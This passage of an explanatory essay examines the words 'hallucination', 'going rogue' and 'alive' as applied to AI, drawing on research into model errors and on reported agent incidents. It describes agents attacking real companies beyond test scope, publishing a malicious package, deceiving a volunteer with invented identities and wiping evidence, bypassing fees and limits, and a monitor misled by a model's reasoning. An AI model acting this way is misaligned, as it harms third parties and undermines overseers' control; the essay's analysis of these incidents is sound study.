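| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that used it would fall in the usual rankings. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the scores at every penalty they tried.

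These rates are for obscure questions, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, and are probably much higher than in everyday use. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had record accuracy of 57% on another knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so it amounts to somewhat under 39% of all questions.

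Benchmarks affect which methods and models developers keep, but OpenAI acknowledges that they don't directly cause the errors. Some evidence suggests that changing the rewards used in training would help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

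### Perception, disorder and exception

Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu objected in Undark (2023) that "hallucinating" implies perception, which a text-only model lacks. Kalai and colleagues agree that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. The comparison is closer when a model gets its own input wrong, as when it miscounts letters it receives only in chunks or summarizes a text and adds a claim the text did not contain. Tait's complaint about FRUMP concerned this kind of error.

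"Hallucinating" also suggests a disorder, which may pass and which a doctor might treat. Bergstrom and Ogbunu reject this too, in a passage that The Wire Science reprinted, because the models produce plausible guesses by design. The way the errors arise supports them, since a base model makes these errors as a result of learning its task well. After that stage, a model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions. Asked the SimpleQA questions in the ordinary way, GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers counted and that it should make its best guess, it got 76.7% wrong. People also guess more under such rules, so the increase in errors does not suggest a disorder.

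Pearson mainly objects that "hallucinating" presents falsehoods as exceptions, which implies that a model normally reports reality. How misleading this is depends on what the model is asked. Models rarely give false answers about capital cities, but GPT-5 gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones on SimpleQA.

### Whether the model is only doing what it always does

Some critics go further and deny that there is any separate event to name. Bender and Inie write that there is "no fundamental difference" between desirable and undesirable outputs for the system, only for the people interpreting them. This must be right in one sense, because the same calculation of probabilities produces both. But bridges that stand and bridges that fall also obey the same physics, and engineers can still find out why one fell. Researchers can likewise test whether true and false outputs differ inside the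 model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of connected internal features, that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names, which suppress the circuit. A question about the unknown "Michael Batkin" leaves the circuit on, so the model declines to answer. When researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if a name activates the familiar-name features but the model has no other information about the person.

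Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten small open models just before they began to answer. They measured how much more strongly each model favoured the best opening for an answer than the best opening for a reply such as "I don't know". This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the chance that the measure ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, and 0.5 is chance level. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that favour answering acted early, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

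For another kind of error, Bender and Inie are nearly right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. This association helps a model to state correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but can also lead it to state that he was born there. The researchers blocked the influence of the person's name on the rest of the calculation, and classed an error as associated if this greatly changed the model's output. In tests on a Llama model, existing detectors recognised unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. After further training, the model refused to answer in 82% of unassociated cases but only 33% of associated ones.

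By these counts, associated errors made up 16% of the Llama model's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. So most false answers in this experiment differed inside the model from true ones, but those that didn't are likely to be more common in ordinary use, where people ask about famous people and places.

The internal difference may not help much in catching errors beyond what the output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from output-side information. Adding the model's internal states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

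### What each replacement claims

Most of the proposed terms make a claim about the cause of an error, and most errors have more than one possible cause.

| Term | What it implies | An error it fits | A case it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Filling a gap in memory without realising it | Three different birthdays for one person | A miscount of letters |
| Bullshit | Indifference to the truth | A claim to have done a calculation that never took place | A model that declines to answer when unsure |
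| Fabrication | Making something up, perhaps on purpose | An invented book title | A popular myth copied from the training text |
| Hasty generalization | Faulty reasoning from too little evidence | Obama's birth in Chicago | An invented birthday |
| AI misinformation | False information that may reach the public | Wrong medical advice | An error that only a tester sees |
| Undesirable output | Somebody did not want it | Any unwelcome error | Fails to separate falsehoods from insults |
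| False statement | It isn't true | Any factual error | A lucky guess with nothing to support it |

Bergstrom and Ogbunu considered "confabulation" closer to the truth than "hallucination". According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, Farquhar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for outputs that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when nothing relevant has changed. Anyone can test whether an answer is arbitrary by asking the question again. The definition also explains why asking twice catches many errors but misses others, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer will pass the check.

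"Bullshit" has the most developed philosophical case. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) takes the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and argues that models cannot care about truth and that their designers built them to produce text that merely looks truthful. It distinguishes two ways a model could qualify and argues that at least one clearly applies.

Frankfurt's own account of bullshit, however, requires a good deal of intention. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to. On that reading, "bullshit" attributes more of a mind to the program than "hallucinate" does. Hicks and colleagues also believe their term is better for predicting what models do. But someone who expected models to be indifferent to truth would not have predicted that Claude declines to answer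 questions about Michael Batkin, or that GPT-5-mini leaves most SimpleQA questions unanswered.

In the scoring example, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. A test-taker should still choose the answer most likely to be true, so truth matters to the score. Kalai and colleagues say that students in this position "bluff", which fits the incentive well, though it is also a human word and suggests awareness.

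Anthropic uses "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, for one case only. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, its answer sometimes described running a calculation, but researchers found no trace of one inside the model. They did find the intermediate step when it was asked for the square root of 0.64. Pearson likes "bullshit" because it covers everything a chatbot outputs, true or false. That broader use may be a useful warning to readers, but reporters still need a word for the false outputs.

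Bender and Inie's "undesirable output" avoids any claim about the model, but it is too broad. Accurate instructions for making a bomb are undesirable, and so is a correct answer in the wrong language. "False statement" also attributes no human qualities to the model, and it is much more exact.

### The objection from psychiatry

Another objection to "hallucinating" applies even if the word misleads nobody about machines. Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo argued in Schizophrenia Bulletin in 2023 that the metaphor is imprecise and could stigmatise people who have hallucinations, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They prefer specific labels such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", partly because knowing the type of error helps engineers find its cause. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, writing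 from a psychiatry department, make the same complaint about stigma in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* (2023) and suggest "AI misinformation" instead.

In *Anthropomorphization Cedes Ground to Artificial Intelligence & LLM Ballyhoo*, Kühn (2025) writes as the relative of someone who is often delusional but has almost never hallucinated. He says "delusional" would be the closer analogy, and finds it offensive to apply either word to a thing. His experience is good evidence that the usage hurts some people, but the argument from analogy can't show whether the usage also makes the public think worse of patients. His objection is also a reason to hesitate over "confabulation", which is a psychiatric term too.

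### Whether the metaphor is dead

The best defence of "hallucination" is that specialists no longer think about its origin. Horokh and Rizzo's definition does not mention perception or illness, and Kalai and colleagues' proofs would be the same if they used the word "error" instead. Replacing the term would also make a large body of research harder to find.

However, specialists don't agree on the definition. The report on nuclear medicine imaging describes published definitions as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Some count only contradictions of known facts, while others include any departure from the user's instructions or source text. Kalai and colleagues note that the word is also commonly used for anything without a basis in the training data. A true but unsupported statement is a hallucination in that sense, but not under Kalai and colleagues' own definition. Two published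 "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things, as the figure for GPT-5.5 shows. A paper can avoid this confusion by stating what it counts as a hallucination.

General readers certainly still associated "hallucinating" with its ordinary meaning in 2023, when somebody wrote to Grammarphobia that a chatbot seemed to be "lying, not hallucinating", comparing the ordinary meanings of both words. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* still calls the term dangerously misleading, though years of headlines may have weakened the association since 2023. A journalist can usually avoid the problem by reporting the error itself. "The chatbot gave three different birthdays, all wrong" is clear to everyone and gives readers a better idea of the cause than any of the nouns.

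## What "going rogue" says about intent and control

"Hallucinating" refers to a model's statements and "going rogue" to an agent's actions. "Going rogue" is the more serious charge because it suggests a motive as well as a fault. Journalists used the phrase so often in 2026 that Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia Journalism Review columnist who objects to it, lost count of the stories.

A rogue trader knows the bank's limits and exceeds them for private reasons. Calling an AI agent "rogue" suggests that it had an order, departed from it and pursued a purpose of its own. The first two points fit the July attack fairly well. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that an attack on outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its test, but concluded that it should continue. The third fits badly because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

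"Escape" has a similar problem. In the Fortune column *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) notes that the word makes models sound like prisoners trying to reach a forbidden outside world. An agent can leave a test environment because the next step of its task lies outside, without any wish to be free.

### Rogue AI in the safety literature

Researchers who study the dangers of AI often use "rogue" without implying a motive. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The definition depends on possible harm and does not mention malice or disobedience.

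Bengio's simplest example is a person who builds a powerful system and tells it to kill as many people as possible. That system would be rogue by his definition even though it did what it was told. In his other examples, nobody wants the harm. A system told to fix climate change might treat people as the main obstacle, or an army might give an agent more autonomy to win a cyberwar and find that it had adopted harmful subgoals. Bengio compares such systems to corporations, which society allows to seek profit within the law. Corporations then look for loopholes, and they can harm people without malice, for example by polluting a river.

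Legislators need a definition that a court can apply. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. One of the three sources of risk in the draft is a model "evading its developer's controls".

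| Use | Must the system break an order? | Must it have its own purpose? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Yes | Yes | Any |
| Bengio's definition | No | No | Potentially catastrophic |
| The controls clause in Anthropic's draft bill | It must evade its developer's controls | No | Risk above the stated threshold |

A newspaper reader who sees that an expert fears "rogue AI" will probably assume the first meaning, but the expert may have meant the second and may be worried about a system that never disobeys anybody. The July attack caused nothing like the harm Bengio had in mind. However, his definition concerns what a system could do, so the attack alone can't show whether the models meet it.

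### Salvaggio's argument

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio makes the fullest case against the word "rogue". In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, he argues that the investigators' findings about the July attack undermine the headlines.

Salvaggio says OpenAI removed its models' safeguards to find out how far they could go. He calls the result "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" OpenAI then set tasks that no model had solved and, he says, gave the agents no way to quit. It also left an internet connection open through the service that fetched software for the agents.

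Salvaggio also describes the 1,200 agents as essentially one model run 1,200 times, since about 95% of them were runs of a single unreleased model. Each additional run can catch a mistake or repeat it. He notes that language models asked for a short story often produce similar ones, frequently about a man named Elias in a lighthouse. Agreement among so many runs is therefore weak evidence of a conspiracy.

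Training accounts for more of the behaviour. Developers reward models for text that leads to answers a program can check. Salvaggio thinks this favours words that keep a line of reasoning going, such as "perhaps", over words that end it. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together. Salvaggio calls the agents a "stochastic flock", many parrots instead of one, and accepts that they succeed at real tasks.

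Salvaggio acknowledges that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But people optimised a model to find security flaws, removed the safeguards and let it run, and they should have expected it to find some. A report that leaves out those decisions presents what he calls a "system from nowhere", as if nobody had made it. He worries less about an emerging intelligence than about the human intelligence that "is retreating" behind the results.

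Salvaggio makes a strong argument about responsibility but exaggerates in places. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms and didn't monitor the run. OpenAI says that it ran the models with weaker safeguards than its products have, and that its monitoring did raise an alarm, but days too late to stop the attack.

Others share the concern. Navaroli wrote in 2024 that when companies present their programs as human-like, they remove accountability for flaws "embedded by human design", and she thinks journalists who borrow the companies' language make this worse. Ahmed argues that people hold companies less responsible if they believe agents act on their own. He also quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, on a wider problem that doesn't depend on the word "rogue", a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer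 and the user can each blame somebody else.

### What the engineering account leaves out

Salvaggio's argument shows that people should have foreseen the attack, but it gives no reason to be less afraid of the next one. He agrees that the flock can do "troubling things". If one set of weights will make the same mistake in a thousand runs, a company that deploys it widely has more to worry about than it would with a thousand different systems.

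The conditions he lists also don't fully explain the attack, because models behave differently under the same conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its own models' break-ins, which included a simplified simulation of the July attack. The simulation gave models an impossible task, an open route to the internet and a message board with notes from other agents. None of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more prone to reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs.

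People choose the training too, as Salvaggio could reply, but they often work on a different team from the people who set up the tests, and they have a different problem to solve. A company that treated the July incident purely as a failure of isolation would fix the network and leave the training unchanged.

Some operational accounts understate what a system did. Anil Seth told the BBC in August that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and instructed them to break into fictional targets, but it had not told them to attack real companies.

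### Four descriptions

"Rogue" is one of several ways to describe an agent that does something its operator did not want. Four others are plainer, and people can check whether each one is accurate.

| Description | Claim | Evidence for it | Who should fix what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A part did not work as designed | The behaviour stops once the part works | Whoever runs the part should repair it |
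| Badly specified goal | The system did what the task or reward called for, which was not what people wanted | The behaviour stops when the task states its limits or allows the system to give up | Whoever writes the tasks and rewards should rewrite them |
| Unauthorised action | Nobody entitled to permit the action had permitted it | Permissions and access logs | The operator should restrict access, monitor it and notify those affected |
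| Disobedience | The system received an order, registered it and acted against it | The behaviour continues although the order is clear and recent | The developer should change the training |

More than one of these terms can apply to the same event. "Unauthorised action" is usually the easiest to establish because it requires no evidence about the model's reasoning, but for the same reason it explains the least. "Disobedience" requires more evidence than any other term except "rogue", which in its ordinary sense also requires the system to have a purpose of its own.

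It also matters which part of the system a description refers to. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), classes Anthropic's cases as a "malfunction" of its models due to misconfigured test environments. The configuration was certainly faulty, but that does not establish a fault in the models, whose conduct has to be judged on separate evidence.

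### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic changed its mind about these events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on 30 July 2026, treated them as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By the end of August, the company was blaming both its operational security and two problems with the models' conduct, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The September assessment added a fourth incident and concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned.

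According to the assessment, the two problems were recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The assessment found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Based on those findings, the models lacked the private purpose that makes a trader rogue.

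All four exercises came from the same outside partner. The models had instructions to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine, but not which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. "Malfunction" therefore describes how each incident started. To learn why the models continued for hours, researchers reran three of the incidents from chosen points, changing the evidence or instructions.

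| Model | What it wrote about its target | What changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | An unmistakable statement that the target was real, or a recent reminder of the scope |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet, until it realised otherwise | It stopped on realising, but seldom did so in reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Hints that nobody had authorised the attack |
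| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Not tested |

Opus 4.7's behaviour is a fairly good example of a badly specified goal. It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and nothing in its instructions ruled this out. It was still reckless, since it hardly ever questioned its assumption, but it went ahead much less often when there were hints that the attack was unauthorised.

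The early version of Opus 4.6 best fits Salvaggio's account. "Rogue" is a particularly poor word for it because it tried to abandon the task eight times, once when its target became unreachable and seven more times later. It had no means of doing so, and went on to break into other parties' systems.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then got into a security company's database. Its notes generally described the setting as simulated. Yet when Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they labeled 79% of it as coming from real systems, while the original run had clearly labeled only 1% that way.

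Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's stated belief that the internet was fake explained the harm. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the test environment barely changed, at about 45%. The belief is therefore at best an incomplete explanation. When the data included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

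The most direct test of disobedience was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| When Mythos 5 received the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Never | 0% |

Mythos 5's own continuing activity seems to have weakened the order's effect. The model followed the order when it was fresh, which a defiant agent would not have done. It did not keep to the order three turns later, so the problem was not merely a lack of information. "Disobedience" describes the 60% of reruns that carried on after the earliest reminder, as long as readers don't take it to mean rebellion. The results also suggest stating the scope close to each risky step and training models to keep to it for longer.

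Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a decision that had probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Employees found the other version more usable, and the company released that one. It now considers leaving out that practice a mistake. Salvaggio fears that talk of a machine's mind distracts people from human decisions, but here researchers who asked what a model believed found a human decision that an account of the faulty network would have left out.

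The finding about concealment does not cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August. Ahmed describes an agent running on Mythos that invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. Agents also wiped evidence of what they had done. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to eSecurity Planet, said that the model had not escaped from its test environment. A reporter who looked only for "escapes" would therefore have missed the clearest case of deception.

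### The October cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the second batch of incidents, which the company considers significantly less severe than the break-ins. Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw, submitted forms it should not have, accessed data behind a restriction or a fee, and got around limits on one of its own tools. "Unintended" in the title refers to what Anthropic's staff intended and leaves open what the model was trying to do.

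Other descriptions of the same cases were harsher. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* uses "break into", a verb associated with crime. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House called the events "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. "Unauthorised" is easy to defend, but "fraudulent" ordinarily implies an intention to deceive. The details in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* suggest that no single word fits all the cases.

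| Case | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A research model submitted a real government form | Malfunction | The practice copy had failed to load, or the model had closed it by accident |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a homicide | Badly specified goal | Its task was to produce examples on random web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms |
| Claude Mythos 5 obtained a state agency's data without paying the fee | Unauthorised action | The agency charged for this access |
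| Haiku 4.5 submitted a form after an instruction to stop before the last step | A mistake that looks like disobedience | It expected another confirmation page |

The last case shows why breaking an order doesn't by itself prove disobedience. The log of submissions alone makes it look as if Haiku 4.5 ignored a direct instruction several times. But the model expected another page, which suggests a mistake rather than defiance. That also changes the remedy, since engineers can block the final button more easily than they can retrain a model.

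The false tip claimed to come from somebody who recalled seeing a person matching the description, though the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks Claude was composing an example, not trying to deceive anyone. The police department had flagged the tip as spam, but objected to an AI system presenting invented information as a witness's account. Both can be right, because text can mislead readers even when it isn't intended to.

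Like the break-ins, most of the October cases involve what Anthropic describes as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. "Claude doesn't stop when it should" is less dramatic than "Claude has gone rogue", but it is more useful for predicting Claude's behavior. A reader would expect trouble when a task is impossible or obstructed, and little trouble when an honest solution is easy.

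### Warnings from ape research

Psychologists have wrongly inferred motives and abilities from behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The chimpanzee Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. They recorded such successes without working out how often a suitable pair of signs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace then documented every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

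Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the evidence for scheming. In a well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. A study of models playing chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, though they may have been bad moves. In another experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers and then reported that the models strategically underperformed, but this result mainly shows that models follow instructions.

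They suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a mundane scenario. A model ordered both to finish a set of problems and to shut down may waver between the two, and a paper can report this as resistance to shutdown. If a model given conflicting information about two desserts wavers just as much, the first result seemed alarming only because the scenario involved shutdown. They would also reserve "deception" for cases where a system gives false information while holding an accurate version internally.

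Some safety researchers would answer that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that people should judge the evidence before deciding how to act on it, since anyone who lowers the standard of proof for frightening claims will end up believing too many of them. They don't argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

The evidence has improved since they wrote. In a statement about the 2026 incident, which Ahmed quotes, their own institute said it had never before seen such clear signs of autonomy and deception outside an artificial scenario, from an agent that nobody had prompted to behave that way. The incident shows that an agent can do this, but it is still an anecdote and doesn't show how often agents do. Anthropic's search provides a little evidence about frequency. It covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other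 case as severe as the four break-ins. But most of the sorting was automatic, and many of the transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely.

The reruns with edited evidence are close to the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, because they changed one thing at a time and measured the result. Fresh simulations are less convincing. In one set, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against about a third for two newer models. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

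Evidence about a system's motives needs the same checks whether it makes the system look guilty or innocent. Summerfield and colleagues warned mostly against taking incriminating notes too literally, but in July Anthropic made that mistake with exculpatory ones. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. One of its automatic monitors was misled in the same way. It flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when researchers removed the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read that reasoning, which described everything as simulated.

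### Whether "rogue" excuses a company

Salvaggio, Navaroli and Ahmed all suspect that talk of rogue machines lets companies avoid responsibility. Employment law can excuse companies in a similar way. Employers are generally liable for harm their staff do in the course of their work, but not for everything a disloyal employee does for private reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an employee published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge.

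A language model is not an employee, and a victim can't sue it, so what matters is what the law requires of the company behind it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a rule, a company could not excuse itself by saying that its model had gone rogue, because it would be admitting that the action was unintended, which is part of what the victim has to show.

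Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care, which could make wording matter more. Such a duty usually requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm it could foresee. "Rogue" suggests that the harm was a surprise, so a defence lawyer might prefer the word. In reply, a claimant's lawyer would use evidence like the removed safeguards, impossible tasks and open connection that Salvaggio lists. Each published incident also makes it harder for the next company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

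A third proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Congress has passed none of these measures, so for now the answer depends on older law and on what officials demand. In October, Philadelphia's police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and the Trump administration said that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with such incidents.

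A rule that holds the developer liable would end Crawford's shell game for victims, who would know whom to sue, but it would not settle who should ultimately bear the cost. Anthropic's outside partner built the exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet, and Anthropic trained the models that kept going once online. If the two companies disputed the bill, a court would need to know how much of the harm came from the faulty set-up and how much from the models' recklessness, and calling the models "rogue" would not help it decide.

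## Whether "alive" applies to a language model, or to a virus

People who object to talk of rogue machines often reply that AI is not alive. Farrier (2026) put that reply in the headline of the guest essay *Please Stop It*, above a line advising readers to be wary of AI "for the right reasons". Adding a comparison, as in "It is not alive, like a virus", makes the reply ambiguous.

Readers may take the sentence as reassurance that AI, unlike a virus, is not alive and so cannot spread or adapt by itself. Or they may take it as a warning that AI, like a virus, can do harm without being alive.

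American readers will probably see a contrast between a language model and a virus, because many of them think viruses are alive. Labotka and Gelman (2022), in *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, asked 238 US adults about either COVID-19 or the common cold. About 80% called viruses alive, and between 82% and 86% thought viruses were dangerous only when alive. Some of them may have used "alive" to mean "still able to infect", as doctors do when they speak of a live vaccine. But anyone who meant literally that viruses are dangerous only when alive believes that a lifeless virus is harmless, and may reason the same way about AI.

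### Definitions of life

Science News' *Are viruses alive, not alive or something in between?* counts more than 120 definitions of life, most of which require metabolism, the chemical reactions that supply a thing with energy. A definition based on metabolism alone would include things that are not alive. *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* gives the example of a car, which in a sense eats, metabolises and excretes. Unlike a car, which does not use its fuel to mend its engine, a living cell uses much of its energy to maintain itself.

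The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this requirement more exact in the 1970s with the term "autopoiesis". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own parts, which carry on the processes and separate the system from its surroundings. In a bacterium, enzymes build the membrane around the cell, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. The definition does not require reproduction, so a sterile mule counts as alive.

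NASA defines life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", as quoted in Salon's *Are viruses alive?* (2022). Darwinian evolution requires copies that differ slightly, pass on their differences and produce unequal numbers of further copies. The definition excludes fire, which spreads and keeps itself going while the fuel lasts, because a new fire inherits nothing from the old one. The word "chemical" excludes all software, so by this definition a language model is not alive, and neither would be a program that grew, repaired itself and reproduced.

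Some researchers would drop that word. Nautilus' *In the beginning there was computation* describes an experiment in which short programs, written in a language called bff, interacted with one another on a laptop. Imperfect copiers appeared almost immediately, and after about 6 million interactions there was an abrupt shift to programs that copied themselves completely. The article calls the result "digital life". The experiment is good evidence that copying can begin without chemistry, but the programs did nothing to keep the laptop running, so they don't meet any definition of life that requires self-maintenance.

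### The biologists' dispute over viruses

Outside a cell, a virus is a particle called a virion, made of genes in a protein coat. To reproduce, it has to get its genes into a living cell, whose machinery then makes new virions. Biologists agree on this but disagree about whether viruses are alive.

David Moreira and Purificación López-García argued in 2009 that viruses are not alive. They imagined a sterile planet with the right conditions for life. If somebody seeded it with every known kind of virus, the particles would only decay slowly, whereas some bacteria would probably survive and colonise it. They concluded that viruses do not reproduce or evolve by themselves, because cells do both for them. They also warned against defining life by evolution alone, since computer viruses that change as they copy themselves would then count as alive.

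A published reply, *Reasons to include viruses in the tree of life*, accepted that biologists might call viruses "pseudo living entities" but would not deny that they are living. López-García and Moreira (2012), in *Viruses in Biology*, later described the question as "a matter of debate" between those who put metabolism first and those who put genes first. The evidence on metabolism has exceptions, since some giant viruses carry genes for enzymes that cells use to release energy (Koonin, Dolja and colleagues, 2021, *Viruses Defined by the Position of the Virosphere within the Replicator Space*).

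Forterre (2011), in *Manipulation of cellular syntheses and the nature of viruses*, argues that the sceptics are wrong to judge viruses by the virion, which is inert but is only one stage in the virus's life cycle. He compares counting virions as viruses to counting fish sperm to estimate the number of fish. He considers the infected cell, which he calls a "virocell", to be the living form. When the virus T4 infects a bacterium, it destroys the bacterium's chromosome, leaving only the virus's genes to direct everything the cell builds.

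But T4 takes over a cell that was already alive, so the metabolism may still belong to the bacterium. Forterre also points out in *The Origin, Nature and Definition of Viruses (and Life)* that the smallest known virus has only one more gene than the smallest known plasmid, a piece of DNA that cells copy and that few people call alive. One gene for a coat protein seems too small a difference to separate the living from the lifeless, and he concludes that there is no clear-cut border.

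Koonin and Starokadomskyy (2016), in *Are viruses alive?*, call the question "effectively without substance", because the answer depends on an arbitrary definition. They ask instead what kind of replicator a virus is. Koonin and colleagues use "replicator" for something that has some control over its own copying but depends on cells for energy and most of its materials. Cells are "reproducers", which pass on their physical structure as well as their genes when they divide. Koonin and Starokadomskyy place replicators on a scale from selfish to cooperative, with viruses that burst their host at the selfish end and viruses that can lie dormant in its genome nearer the middle.

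Eugene Koonin told Salon that the question of whether viruses are alive was interesting and useful. By his own definition they are not, but he doubts that anyone can show a definition of life to be correct. His replicator account is the most helpful of the three for thinking about software, because it focuses on things people can observe, such as what controls the copying and who supplies the energy.

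### From a bacterium to a running agent

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a computer virus as code that copies itself into other programs. The virus spreads further when somebody runs one of those programs, so it depends on a host much as a biological virus does. The table compares it with the other cases.

| Criterion | Bacterium | Virus | Computer virus | Stored model weights | Running agent |
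|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself by its own metabolism | Yes | No as a virion; Forterre says yes as an infected cell | No | No | No |
| Produces its own parts (autopoiesis) | Yes | Only by means of a cell | No | No | No; it adds text and files, but not computers or weights |
| Fits NASA's definition | Yes | Disputed, because it evolves but needs a cell | No, not chemical | No, not chemical | No, not chemical |
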